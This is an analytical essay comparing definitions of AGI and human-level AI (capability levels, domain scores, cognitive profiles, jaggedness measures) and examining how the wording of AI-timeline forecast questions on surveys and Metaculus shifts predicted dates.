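Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2024) proposed Levels of AGI in *Position*. The scheme rates a system's performance and its generality separately. For each task, a tester finds adults who have the relevant skill and measures the share of them that the system outperforms. Level 1, "Emerging", means about as good as an unskilled person or somewhat better. Level 2, "Competent", starts at the 50th percentile of skilled adults, Level 3, "Expert", at the 90th, and Level 4, "Exceptional", at the 99th. At Level 5, "Superhuman", the system outperforms everyone. A general system gets the highest level it reaches on most cognitive tasks. In September 2023 that put ChatGPT at Level 1, because it was competent at short essays and simple coding but not at mathematics or questions of fact. The scheme rates narrow systems on the same levels, with Deep Blue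 at Level 4 for chess.

Level 2 is harder to reach than it sounds, because the reference population changes with each task. Morris and colleagues compare a system's English writing only with that of adults who are literate and fluent in English. By the same logic, a Competent AGI would have to match the median accountant at accounting, the median translator at translation and the median chemist at chemistry, which no single person can do.

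Morris and colleagues also deliberately left out a list of tasks and the share of them a system must pass. They expected the share to be very high but below 100 per cent, since people's abilities are uneven too. A tester can still rule out a level by finding things that people can typically do and the system cannot. Confirming a level would take a broad benchmark to which testers keep adding new tasks. In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd finds the requirement of "a wide range" of tasks vague. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object to the choice between "narrow" and "general" and propose five degrees of generality instead. The levels are useful for describing gradual progress and linking different risks to different stages, but they cannot settle whether a particular system has reached a given level.

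*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) filled both gaps. It defines AGI as a system at least as capable as "a well-educated adult" across an equally wide range of mental abilities. Its tasks come from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built from more than a century of statistical work on how people's scores on different mental tests correlate. The theory yields ten domains, each worth 10 points, which are divided among narrower abilities. Long-term memory storage, for example, gives 4 points for linking unrelated things, 3 for remembering stories and events, and 3 for exact recall. A grader tests the system on the tasks and adds up its points, and a total of 100 per cent counts as AGI.

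| Domain (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

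In August 2026 the project page of Hendrycks and colleagues still gave scores for only these two older models, so the 57 per cent figure does not apply to GPT-6 Astra or its rivals.

The score is useful for diagnosis because it shows where GPT-5 lost points, but it is less closely tied to actual people. Burnell and colleagues say that existing efforts of this kind lack robust comparisons with human performance. Hendrycks and colleagues say that 100 per cent represents a "highly proficient" person who has mastered every domain, rather than someone with a college degree, so many graduates would presumably score lower. They also acknowledge that different graders may arrive at different totals.

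Burnell and colleagues would measure the people as well. Their protocol has three steps:

1. Test the system on tasks for each of ten faculties: perception, generation of outputs such as speech and actions, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition, executive functions such as planning, problem solving, and social cognition.
2. Give the same tasks to a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, roughly a US high-school diploma.
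3. Plot, for each faculty, the percentage of those people that the system outperforms.

They do not add up the ten results. A system below the median on any faculty has a significant weakness. A system above the median on all ten can match "at least 50% of the human sample", and one at the 99th percentile on all ten can match almost anyone in it.

The 50 per cent figure understates what such a system would have achieved. If the ten faculties were unrelated in people, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median on all of them. They are related, but even with a correlation of 0.5 between every pair and normally distributed scores, the share would be only one in eleven. A system slightly above the median on every faculty is therefore more evenly capable than most of the people it is compared with. So far Burnell and colleagues have published profiles only for hypothetical systems.

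OpenAI's 2018 charter, as quoted by Morris and colleagues, defines artificial general intelligence as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". To apply this definition, a tester would have to list kinds of paid work, decide whether "most" refers to jobs, hours or wages, and choose which workers to compare the system with. The definition suits questions about employment. Morris and colleagues object that some abilities connected with intelligence, such as emotional intelligence, have no clear market price. Hendrycks and colleagues object to definitions based on profit because the iPhone has earned billions without being generally intelligent.

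OpenAI later described a separate scale to its staff, as Goldman (2024) reported that July in *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress*. Level 1 covers conversational chatbots. Level 2 systems do basic problem-solving as well as a person with a doctorate who has no tools. Level 3 systems take actions, Level 4 systems help with invention, and Level 5 systems do the work of a whole organisation. Executives reportedly placed the company at Level 1 and close to Level 2. Goldman noted that AGI does not appear on the scale. The levels describe kinds of use more than amounts of ability, so a system could take actions (Level 3) without solving problems as well as someone with a doctorate (Level 2). The scale is therefore more useful for planning products than for comparing AI with people.

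ARC Prize, the organisation behind the ARC puzzles, follows Chollet in treating intelligence as efficiency at learning new skills. Suppose two systems start with the same knowledge and master the same unfamiliar game, one after ten attempts and the other after a thousand. The first is more intelligent by this definition, even though they now play equally well. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes the latest version of ARC as a test of abstract reasoning that combines novelty, ambiguity, planning and adaptation. This approach separates learning from stored skill better than the others in the group, but it covers a much narrower range of abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues place the ARC challenge under on-the-spot reasoning, which is worth 10 of their 100 points.

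| Definition | Tasks | People | Threshold | Combining abilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levels of AGI, Morris and colleagues | A wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills | Adults who have the skill in question | 50th, 90th or 99th percentile; above everyone at the top level | "Most" tasks must reach the level |
| AGI score, Hendrycks and colleagues | Ten cognitive domains | A well-educated adult | 100% | Sum with equal weights |
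| Cognitive profile, Burnell and colleagues | Ten cognitive faculties | Adults with at least upper secondary education | None fixed; the median and 99th percentile serve as markers | Kept separate |
| OpenAI's charter | Economically valuable work | "Humans" | Outperforms them | "Most" of the work |
| OpenAI's five levels | From conversation to running an organisation | A person with a doctorate, at Level 2 only | No score given | Not stated |
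| Skill-learning efficiency, ARC Prize | Unfamiliar puzzles and games | An ordinary person new to the puzzle | None fixed | Efficiency across a range of tasks |

### Combining uneven abilities

Suppose a system is at the 95th percentile of people on nine abilities and at the 5th on the tenth. Its average is

$$\frac{9 \times 95 + 5}{10} = 86$$

and its weakest ability is at 5. If the milestone is the 50th percentile, the system passes easily by the first rule and fails badly by the second. It also passes under Levels of AGI, unless the share of tasks required is above 90 per cent.

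Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, shows that these rules are two points on a continuous range. The general formula is

$$M_p = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

where $s_i$ is the score on ability $i$, $n$ is the number of abilities, and $p$ controls how far strengths can make up for weaknesses. With $p = 1$ this is the ordinary average. As $p$ approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, which for ten abilities is the tenth root of all the scores multiplied together. With $p = -1$ it is the harmonic mean, which penalises low scores more heavily, and as $p$ falls further the result approaches the lowest score. Fourati's own measure takes the average of $M_p$ over all values of $p$ from −1 to 1.

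| Rule | Example system | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average | 86 | 58 |
| Geometric mean | 71 | 16 |
| Harmonic mean | 34 | 0 |
| Weakest ability | 5 | 0 |
| Fourati's combined measure | 66 | 24 |

The GPT-5 average is 58 here because Fourati used slightly different domain scores. The low figures in that column come almost entirely from one domain, long-term memory storage, where GPT-5 scored zero. A single zero makes the geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaced it with a tiny positive number. The result of 16 depends on the size of that number, and with a minimum of 1 per cent the same calculation gives about 39.

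Fourati defends the combined measure by noting that GPT-5's scores on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier set of ARC puzzles, were between 10 and 18 per cent, closer to 24 than to 58. This is weak support, because any sufficiently hard test produces low percentages, and two similar percentages need not measure the same thing.

The better argument for judging a system by its weakest ability is that real tasks use several abilities at once. Hendrycks and colleagues compare a mind to an engine held back by its worst component. In their example, a system scores 90 per cent overall but cannot store long-term memories, so it has to relearn its user's business in every conversation. Burnell and colleagues likewise expect a system with a significant weakness in one faculty to fail at some things most people can do, although they say researchers still need to establish how each faculty relates to practical work.

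Averaging has practical advantages. An average rises when any ability improves, whereas the lowest score rises only when the weakest ability does, as Fourati concedes. Averaging is also less vulnerable to measurement error, because the lowest of ten imprecise scores is often one that error has lowered. And the weakest-ability rule would imply that a deaf person who scored close to zero on auditory processing lacks general intelligence, which is absurd.

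People can often work around a weakness, but AI systems may not be able to. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) gives the example of a student who procrastinates, gets a D on a midterm and then works twice as hard. Noticing the problem and changing course takes a kind of metacognition that the paper finds lacking in current models. Developers can build some workarounds for them. Hendrycks and colleagues describe using very long inputs to make up for missing memory, such as giving a model an entire codebase at once. They say this method is expensive and fails on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context.

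Whether the AGI score uses the average or the lowest domain score affects only results below 100 per cent. No domain can earn more than 10 points, so a system reaches 100 per cent only with full marks in all ten, when the average and the lowest score are the same. GPT-5 was more than halfway there by the average but had barely started by the lowest score.

The results of both rules also depend on how the definition divides up the mind. Three of the ten domains that Hendrycks and colleagues use are kinds of memory, while Burnell and colleagues treat memory as a single faculty. Merging the three into one domain, with all domains still weighted equally, would raise GPT-5's average from 57 to 65 and its lowest score from 0 to 27.

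Performance is also uneven within each ability. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes models that answer one question correctly and then confidently give a wrong answer to a very similar one. It cites a field experiment in which AI improved management consultants' performance on some realistic tasks and worsened it on others that looked similar. A high average score is little help to users who cannot tell which tasks the AI will do well.

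The right rule for combining results depends on what the verdict is for. Coey points out in *On Jaggedness* that the best performance matters most in research, because one correct proof can be enough. The worst matters most in conversations with vulnerable users, because a single terrible one can do serious harm. An average is reasonable for tracking progress, but a claim that a system can take over any cognitive task from a person requires a minimum on every ability.

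Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, accept that a system's lowest general level should determine its AGI level, and propose reporting its unevenness separately. For each task they subtract the human average from the model's score and divide by the human standard deviation, which measures how widely people's scores vary. They cap the result at, for example, 3 in either direction, so that one extreme score cannot dominate. The jaggedness index is the standard deviation of these capped results:

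$$J = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(z_i - \bar{z}\right)^2}$$

Here $z_i$ is the capped result on task $i$, $\bar{z}$ is the average of these results and $N$ is the number of tasks. A system that is above people by the same amount on every task, or below them by the same amount on every task, has an index of zero.

For example, they compare two Google models on a mathematics competition and on ARC-AGI-1. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1.99 standard deviations above the human average in mathematics and 1.02 below it on the puzzles, which gives an index of 1.50. Gemini 3 Pro did better on both tasks, scoring 2.29 above the average in mathematics and 0.47 above it on the puzzles. Its two scores were also closer together, so its index was lower, at 0.91.

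The index does not show whether a system's strengths outnumber its weaknesses. The example system with nine strengths and one weakness has an index of about 0.99 if human scores follow a normal distribution. A system with nine weaknesses and one strength has the same index, so the number is useful only alongside a level or a full profile.

### Why matching people everywhere means exceeding them

AI Impacts pointed out that the first system to match people on every skill will be far better than them at many, because abilities do not all reach human level at the same time. If ten abilities pass human level one at a time, a year apart, the system reaches the milestone only with the tenth, and by then the first has had nine more years to improve.

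This reasoning holds only if abilities keep improving after they pass human level. It does not apply to tasks such as spelling a list of common words, where a careful person can already get a perfect score and a system can at best match it. Most of what the definitions cover, including mathematics, reasoning, speed and breadth of knowledge, can improve well beyond the level of the average adult.

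*From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses a looser standard, defining AGI as median human performance on most cognitive tasks, but still predicts that the first such system will be superhuman on many of them because current models already are. A stricter rule for combining abilities delays the milestone, which makes the first system to reach it more superhuman.

Morris and colleagues think that a very uneven system could transform society long before it reaches human level on everything, if it is strong in the right areas. They add that these strengths probably need some support from other abilities, since brilliant mathematical reasoning may achieve little without basic memory and planning. How much support they need is still unknown.

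### Conditions the definitions leave out

The definitions rarely include a limit on what the AI can cost. AI Impacts distinguishes human-level AI "at any cost", which matters for safety even if it is expensive, from human-level AI "at human cost", which is cheap enough to compete for jobs.

The gap between achieving human-level AI at any cost and achieving it at human cost could be short or long. AI Impacts observed that few applications cost more than ten times as much to run as a person, which suggests that costs would soon fall to the human level, but that some cost far more. If a system cost a thousand times as much as a worker and its price halved every year, it would take about ten years to become competitive. Forecasts of the two milestones could therefore differ by a decade even if the forecasters agreed about the technology.

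Definitions differ in how they treat speed. Hendrycks and colleagues make it one of their ten domains, in which GPT-5 earned 3 points for quick reading, writing and arithmetic and none for tasks that mostly involved images, sound or reaction times. Burnell and colleagues would measure it separately, alongside their ten faculties, because it depends partly on hardware and network connections. They note that a system that fixes a bug in one minute is much more useful than one that takes six hours, but the two would get the same score on a test of correctness alone.

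Most of the definitions leave out physical work. Hendrycks and colleagues exclude motor skills and touch because they want to measure the mind rather than its sensors and muscles. The 2024 levels scheme counts physical ability as extra generality but does not require it. Burnell and colleagues include control of a body or robot under generation, one of the abilities they list. OpenAI's charter does not exclude physical work, which is a large share of paid work, but Morris and colleagues doubt that the company meant to include it, since OpenAI closed its robotics research division in 2021. By most of these standards, a system could be AGI without being able to do the work of the dishwasher or the roofer's helper in Nilsson's employment test. Hendrycks and colleagues have a separate name, "Replacement AI", for systems that do almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more cheaply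 than people.

Morris and colleagues also argue that a system should qualify as AGI once it has been shown to do the tasks, whether or not anyone uses it for them. Otherwise laws, ethical objections or public distrust could keep a system with every necessary ability from counting as AGI. AI Impacts similarly argues that if a few diners always prefer human waiters, a rule that AI must replace every waiter would hold back the milestone for a trivial reason. But what a system can do in a test may differ from what its users get out of it. Morris and colleagues rated DALL-E 2, an image generator, as Expert for the quality of its best pictures, but suggested that it might be only Competent in practice because most people found it too hard to write good instructions for it.

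Only some definitions also require autonomy. OpenAI's charter requires AGI to be "highly autonomous". Morris and colleagues rate autonomy on a separate scale, from no AI to a fully autonomous agent, because people can choose to run a very capable system as a tool under close control. A system used this way could qualify as AGI under their levels scheme but not under OpenAI's definition.

### The case against a single milestone

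Some critics think better wording will not help. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that "human-level" has no well-defined meaning, because people differ in education, culture and access to tools, and because there is no natural set of tasks or agreed way to combine abilities. Its description of the phrase as a "sociological comparison" is fair, but a standard can still be useful if it is set by agreement, as the metre first was. Burnell and colleagues choose a population and a set of faculties in this way. The criticism does show that any resulting verdict holds only for those choices.

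Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, object to AGI as a goal and identify six traps that talk of AGI makes worse. One is an illusion of consensus. Two laboratories could both say they are working towards AGI while using different definitions from among those above. For example, a system that cannot judge rhythm or music could satisfy OpenAI's charter but could never reach 100 per cent on the AGI score, which includes points for both. Other traps are presuming that goals are free of values and treating the exclusion of other communities and disciplines as normal. The paper recommends that researchers state specific goals, pursue several worthwhile ones at once and include more people in choosing them.

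A precise definition resolves the complaint about a lack of consensus, at least among those who adopt it, but it does not show that the defined system is worth building. Someone could fully accept the scoring of Hendrycks and colleagues and still prefer to spend the money on a narrow system for medical diagnosis.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue instead, in AI Snake Oil's *AGI is not a milestone*, that AGI marks no sudden change in what AI systems can do or in their effects. They ask why, if AGI is so momentous, it would not be obvious when someone had built it. They also argue that a company's declaration that it has built AGI gives businesses, policymakers and safety researchers nothing to act on. According to a summary by Harvard's Berkman Klein Center (2025), their reason is that the effects of AI depend on its gradual spread through society.

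When the essay appeared in May 2025, at least one company did have a reason to act on a declaration of AGI. Goldman had reported a year earlier that OpenAI's board could decide when the company had attained AGI, and that Microsoft's licences did not cover such a system. But the two firms had written this consequence into a contract and could remove it. According to *Why there is no AGI*, a personal blog post by natlikethat, they did so in April 2026 and replaced the clause with a fixed date in 2032.

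The argument from gradual spread is strongest for the wider economy, where firms have to reorganise work, train staff and satisfy regulators before a new ability changes much. It is weaker for dangers that need only one user. A developer can use a system for its own research as soon as the system is capable enough, and a criminal need not wait for an industry to adapt. For these cases, AI Impacts' "at any cost" sense of human-level remains relevant even if no business has adopted the system.

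Morris and colleagues reply to a related criticism, that jaggedness, or unevenness across abilities, has made the idea of AGI obsolete. They argue that a system's floor, the general level below which its abilities do not fall, is informative in ways that its best abilities are not. A complicated attack usually requires reasoning, coding and specialist knowledge together, so a rising floor may be an early warning even when no single ability stands out. They also suspect that uneven systems will mostly assist workers, while systems with even abilities could replace workers quickly once they are cheap enough. Both ideas are plausible but remain hypotheses, and Morris and colleagues call for research to test the link between jaggedness and real risks.

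*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) proposes replacing human-level AGI with a different target, the speed at which a system adapts to important tasks, including ones people cannot do. This resembles ARC Prize's emphasis on efficient learning but does not limit the tasks to those within human ability. Much of the definition then depends on what "important" means, as it did on "human-level" before, because someone still has to choose the tasks and decide how fast a system must adapt.

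People writing safety rules can avoid some of this dispute by using narrower milestones. Hendrycks and colleagues list several that could arrive before or after AGI. "Pandemic AI" can engineer and produce a new pathogen that could cause a pandemic, "Cyberwarfare AI" can plan and carry out sophisticated attacks on critical infrastructure, and "Recursive AI" can do all of AI research and development without people. Each milestone still needs a test and a threshold, but a tester can check for one of these abilities without deciding how much weight to give a system's memory or sense of rhythm.

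## Turning the definition into a forecast question

A forecast question needs a deadline, a way to settle the answer and wording that everyone interprets the same way. Wording alone can shift forecasts by decades. The clearest evidence comes from surveys in which AI researchers predicted dates for what looks like the same event, described in two ways.

### Every task or every occupation

AI Impacts has surveyed researchers four times since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 round, which had 2,778 respondents. One random group gave dates for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which requires machines to beat human workers on quality and cost at every task. Another gave dates for the full automation of labour, which requires the same for every occupation. Both groups were told to judge feasibility and ignore adoption.

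An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. Full automation should therefore come no later than HLMI, but respondents in every round have forecast it decades later.

| Survey taken | HLMI, 50% chance by | Full automation of labour, 50% chance by | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
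| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The 2138 date comes from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which gives it as 122 years from the survey. AI Impacts published the 2024 results only in September 2026. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio, the results came from 1,580 respondents and were more than 18 months old when they were published. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less in the venues AI Impacts drew its list from.

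One possible explanation for the gap is framing, where people answer equivalent questions differently. The 2023 survey measured a framing effect while keeping the definition the same. Half the respondents named the years by which HLMI would have a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance, and the other half gave its chance within 10, 20 and 40 years. The combined answers put the 50 per cent date 17 years away for the first group and 34 years away for the second. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reports the same inconsistency in the raw answers. The median answer for the 50 per cent date was 20 years, but people asked for the chance within 20 years gave a median of 30 per cent. Nobody knows which format is more accurate, so the survey team gives them equal weight.

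Respondents also answered more preparatory questions before the one about occupations. They estimated when the work of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, and named an occupation they expected to be among the last. Thinking about hard cases may have led them to give later dates. Only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

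The two questions may also have meant different things to respondents. Grace and colleagues suggest that people may have pictured physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks". Respondents' views on which jobs would be among the last to be automated give this little support, since the largest group was computer and mathematical work, followed by the sciences. Another suggestion is that people gave the date when employers would adopt the machines, despite the instruction not to. *My AI Opinions*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives a 50 per cent chance that AI could do 90 per cent of knowledge-work jobs by 2034, and a 50 per cent chance that AI would be doing half of them less than ten years after that point. A delay of that size would explain only a small part of the 69-year gap.

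If neither framing nor meaning explains the gap, the answers are incoherent. Different people answered the two questions, so each person may have been consistent, but the group's two dates cannot both be right if the questions are equivalent. Adamczewski found that the probabilities respondents gave for full automation by 2080 or 2100 clustered near zero and near certainty. A date between the two groups' forecasts therefore describes hardly anyone's view. The split could mean that respondents understood the question differently, or that they understood it the same way and disagreed deeply about the answer. AI Impacts could learn more by asking the same people both questions and having them explain any difference. It already has trial respondents think aloud about what its questions mean, according to the *FAQ* on its methods.

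Adamczewski prefers to combine the two sets of answers, which gives a 20 per cent chance by 2048, 50 per cent by 2073 and 80 per cent by 2103. Combining them makes sense if the gap between them is a framing effect, but if the two questions differ in meaning, the combined forecast isn't an answer to either. He also found that the HLMI date has been reported far more widely than the later one, so most readers have seen only the more dramatic date.

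Forecast questions that use the label HLMI can still define it differently. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) uses it for machines that can collectively do *almost* all economically relevant tasks. Changing "all" to "almost all" can move a forecast by decades. In a 2018 survey reported in *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019), the median respondent gave a 50 per cent chance of automating 90 per cent of paid human tasks within 25 years, and the same chance of automating 99 per cent within 50 years.

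The choice of respondents matters as well. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that half of one group, roughly junior AI professionals, expected HLMI by 2030. An October 2026 Cybernews poll of 103 researchers defined AGI as doing a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian report on the poll, says that 22.3 per cent thought such a system already existed and another 43.7 per cent expected one within five years. The sample is small, and the definition is much easier to satisfy than "every task".

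### Two lists of tests on Metaculus

Metaculus, a website that collects and combines forecasts, defines general AI by a list of tests rather than with words such as "every task". It has one question on the first "weakly general" AI and a harder one on the first general AI system. *How would we evaluate if an AI is an AGI?* sets out the criteria for the easier question, and Longterm Wiki reproduces those for the harder one.

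| | Weakly general AI | First general AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | A Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize | A two-hour adversarial Turing test with text, images and audio |
| Knowledge and language | 90% on Winograd schemas | 90% on average, and 75% in every subject, on the MMLU multiple-choice test |
| Mathematics or programming | 75th percentile on the SAT mathematics section, from images of the pages | 90% of interview-level problems in the APPS programming benchmark, at the first attempt |
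| Action | All 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, with under 100 hours of play | Assembling a complicated model car from instructions |
| Community forecast, July 2026 | August 2028 | October 2032 |

These dates come from Metaculus's question list of 26 July 2026, which predates the release of GPT-6 Astra in September. Both questions require a single system to pass all four tests, which matters because developers often have several systems with different strengths. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) points out that OpenAI credited its proposed proof of the Navier–Stokes problem to a more capable internal model, not Astra.

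Some of the easier tests are no longer much use to forecasters. A Winograd schema is a sentence such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", where the reader has to work out what "it" refers to. Programs reached 90 per cent on the original set in 2019. AGI Society quotes a score of 97.6 per cent for Astra on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, so school mathematics is no obstacle either. But the full rules also require the training data to contain fewer than ten SAT exams. Outsiders cannot check this unless the developer discloses the data, so it may be impossible to judge whether a system with the required ability meets the criterion.

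The Loebner contest has not run since 2019. The Loebner criterion can still be applied because it requires only a test of that type, so Metaculus's administrators must decide what is similar enough. The Atari criterion is still easy to judge, but someone has to have a general system play the game and count the hours.

The harder list includes MMLU, but Gema and colleagues (2024), in *Are We Done with MMLU?*, found errors in 57 per cent of the virology questions they examined. A system could therefore know virology and still miss the required 75 per cent, or pass by memorising the faulty answer key. Under a published copy of the rules, the question can be resolved by a demonstration, a confident and credible statement from the developer, or a majority vote of a three-person committee.

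A list of tests can also fail to measure the general ability that the question is about. A forum post, *None of these indicators actually imply that the “AGI” meeting them would be dangerous or catastrophic to humanity*, describes a hypothetical GPT-5 trained further on SAT problems, Winograd schemas and *Montezuma's Revenge*. This single system could do all three and explain its answers, but the extra training would probably make it worse at unrelated tasks. The Turing test is the only item on the easier list that might reveal this weakness, because the judges can ask about anything.

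### The Turing test as a criterion

*On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) argues that the Turing test is the hardest of the four easier criteria because it is the only adversarial one. A judge who notices a weakness can pursue it. In practice, the test's difficulty depends on who the judges are and how long they have.

In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Jones and Bergen recruited undergraduates and online participants as judges. Each judge held two text conversations at once for five minutes, one with a person and one with a machine, and then chose which was the person. When GPT-4.5 was told to adopt a humanlike persona, judges chose it over the real person 73 per cent of the time. They chose ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s with almost no ability to reason, 23 per cent of the time, seven points below the 30 per cent threshold in Turing's forecast.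 ELIZA's result suggests that five minutes with untrained judges is a weak test.

A two-hour test is 24 times as long as a five-minute one. A judge could teach both participants an invented game, change the subject, and return to the game an hour later to see who remembers the rules. Judges who study language models would also know which weaknesses to test. The harder Metaculus question requires judges to ask difficult questions that favour the human, so GPT-4.5's result does not satisfy it. But one well-designed demonstration would be enough, and the question does not specify the number of judges. If a single judge had to choose between one person and one machine, a random guess would pick the machine as the human half the time.

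The test also rewards impersonation. A system that readily admits to being a machine, or answers too quickly and knows too much, fails no matter how capable it is. Developers have little commercial reason to train systems to impersonate people, and the criterion could stay unresolved for years because nobody runs the test. AGI Society's comparison of Astra with proposed tests of general intelligence has only evidence from earlier GPT models for the imitation game.

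### Eight tasks out of ten

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, and Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, used a longer list of tasks for a bet on AI at the end of 2027. According to AGI Society, they proposed ten substantially different tasks and treated success on at least eight as strong evidence of generality. The tasks include following the plot of a film the system has never seen, writing over 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description, and turning mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check.

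The margin of two makes the list more robust than the Metaculus criteria, where one test that nobody can judge can keep the whole question from resolving. It also makes a pass less specific, because any of 56 combinations of eight or more tasks would count, and two systems could both pass with only six successes in common.

Three of the ten tasks are to write books of Pulitzer quality, write screenplays of Oscar quality and make discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize. A system can miss only two tasks, so it must complete at least one of these three, which are the hardest to judge. Nobel committees often wait decades before deciding whether a discovery deserves the prize. The wager is much closer than an SAT score to what people mean by general intelligence, but its outcome may depend on the judges' taste in screenplays.

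### The professional standard and its date

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, used a more demanding definition in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). It required AGI to outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. In April and May 2026, the median expert on its panel gave an 80 per cent chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the median date was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, who have unusually good records of prediction.

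The median date of 2050 assumes that the milestone arrives this century, so it makes arrival sound sooner than the full forecast implies. If the chance of arrival this century is 80 per cent and half of that falls by 2050, the chance of arrival by 2050 is only about 40 per cent. The overall chance reaches 50 per cent when 62.5 per cent of the conditional probability has accumulated (0.5 divided by 0.8), which happens after 2050. This calculation is approximate because the two medians, 80 per cent and 2050, may come from different experts.

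| Milestone | What has to happen | 50% date |
|---|---|---|
| Weakly general AI (Metaculus) | One system passes four tests | 2028 |
| First general AI system (Metaculus) | One system passes four harder tests, including a physical one | 2032 |
| HLMI (AI Impacts) | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than workers | 2042 |
| AGI (Forecasting Research Institute) | AI beats the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if before 2100 |
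| Full automation of labour (AI Impacts) | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than workers | 2098 |

These dates are forecasts for different questions, so they do not show a 70-year disagreement about one event. The gaps between them also don't measure how much harder one milestone is than another, because different people made the forecasts, at different times and in different formats. For example, HLMI is stricter than the Forecasting Research Institute's AGI in two respects, since it covers physical tasks and has to be cheaper than people, yet its date is eight years earlier.

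A clean comparison needs the same forecasters and nested criteria. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* comes closer by ranking three questions by strictness. It places the question from the XPT, a forecasting tournament, between the two on Metaculus because the XPT question contains some but not all of the harder Metaculus question's criteria. Giving the XPT question a later date than the harder one would be an obvious mistake, since anything that met the harder question's criteria would also meet the XPT question's.

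### Rewriting a vague question

"Will there be human-level AI by 2030?" leaves almost everything open. "By 2030" could mean before the year starts or before it ends. "Be" could mean that a system exists in a laboratory or that anyone can buy it. "Human-level" leaves open the cost, skills and quality of work that AI Impacts identified. The right choices depend on what the forecast is for. Suppose an employer wants to know whether AI will be able to take over desk work. The question could become:

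Will at least one AI system pass the following test by the end of 31 December 2030, UTC? Before the question opens, the organiser draws 20 occupations at random from a published list of jobs that people can do entirely at a computer. Practitioners in each occupation write ten assignments that take a professional up to eight hours, and keep them secret until the test. Twenty people with at least three years' experience in each occupation do the assignments with the same files, software and time limit as the AI system. Other practitioners grade the work without knowing who or what produced it. The system passes an occupation if its average grade is at least that of the median person, and passes the test if it passes at least 18 of the 20 occupations. It must be a single version on public sale, get no human help and cost no more per assignment than the professional's pay. A named evaluator tests,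 once, the three systems on public sale that rank highest on a named capability index on 1 October 2030. If the evaluator does not finish by the deadline, the question is void.

Two strangers could read the forecast question and expect the same answer from the same results. But each rule that prevents a dispute over the answer also excludes something an employer might care about.

| Choice | Argument it prevents | Price in relevance |
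|---|---|---|
| Random computer-based jobs | Which work counts | Surgeons, roofers and most shop staff drop out |
| Assignments of up to eight hours | Whether the system "can do the job" | Learning over months and keeping clients go untested |
| The median experienced person | Which people the system has to match | A pass reveals little about the best professionals |
| 18 occupations out of 20 | Whether one failure is decisive | The two failures may be the jobs the employer needs |
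| Public sale at human cost | Whether an expensive prototype counts | The most capable system may be unreleased |
| One test in late 2030 | Whether an earlier demonstration counts | A system that could have passed in 2028 is not recorded until 2030 |

The test is also expensive. Twenty people doing ten assignments in each of 20 occupations produce 4,000 pieces of work, which could take up to 32,000 hours. At 50 dollars an hour, that is 1.6 million dollars before grading. Unless the money is set aside in advance, forecasters would have to guess whether the test will happen. The void rule keeps that guess out of the answer, whereas counting a missing test as "no" would treat a lack of funding as a lack of AI capability.

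A question about danger instead of jobs would drop the requirements that the system be on public sale and cost about as much as a human worker. The evaluator would then need the developer's permission to test an unreleased system, and the question could go unanswered if the developer refused.

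## Testing people: who takes the test, under what conditions, and which score counts

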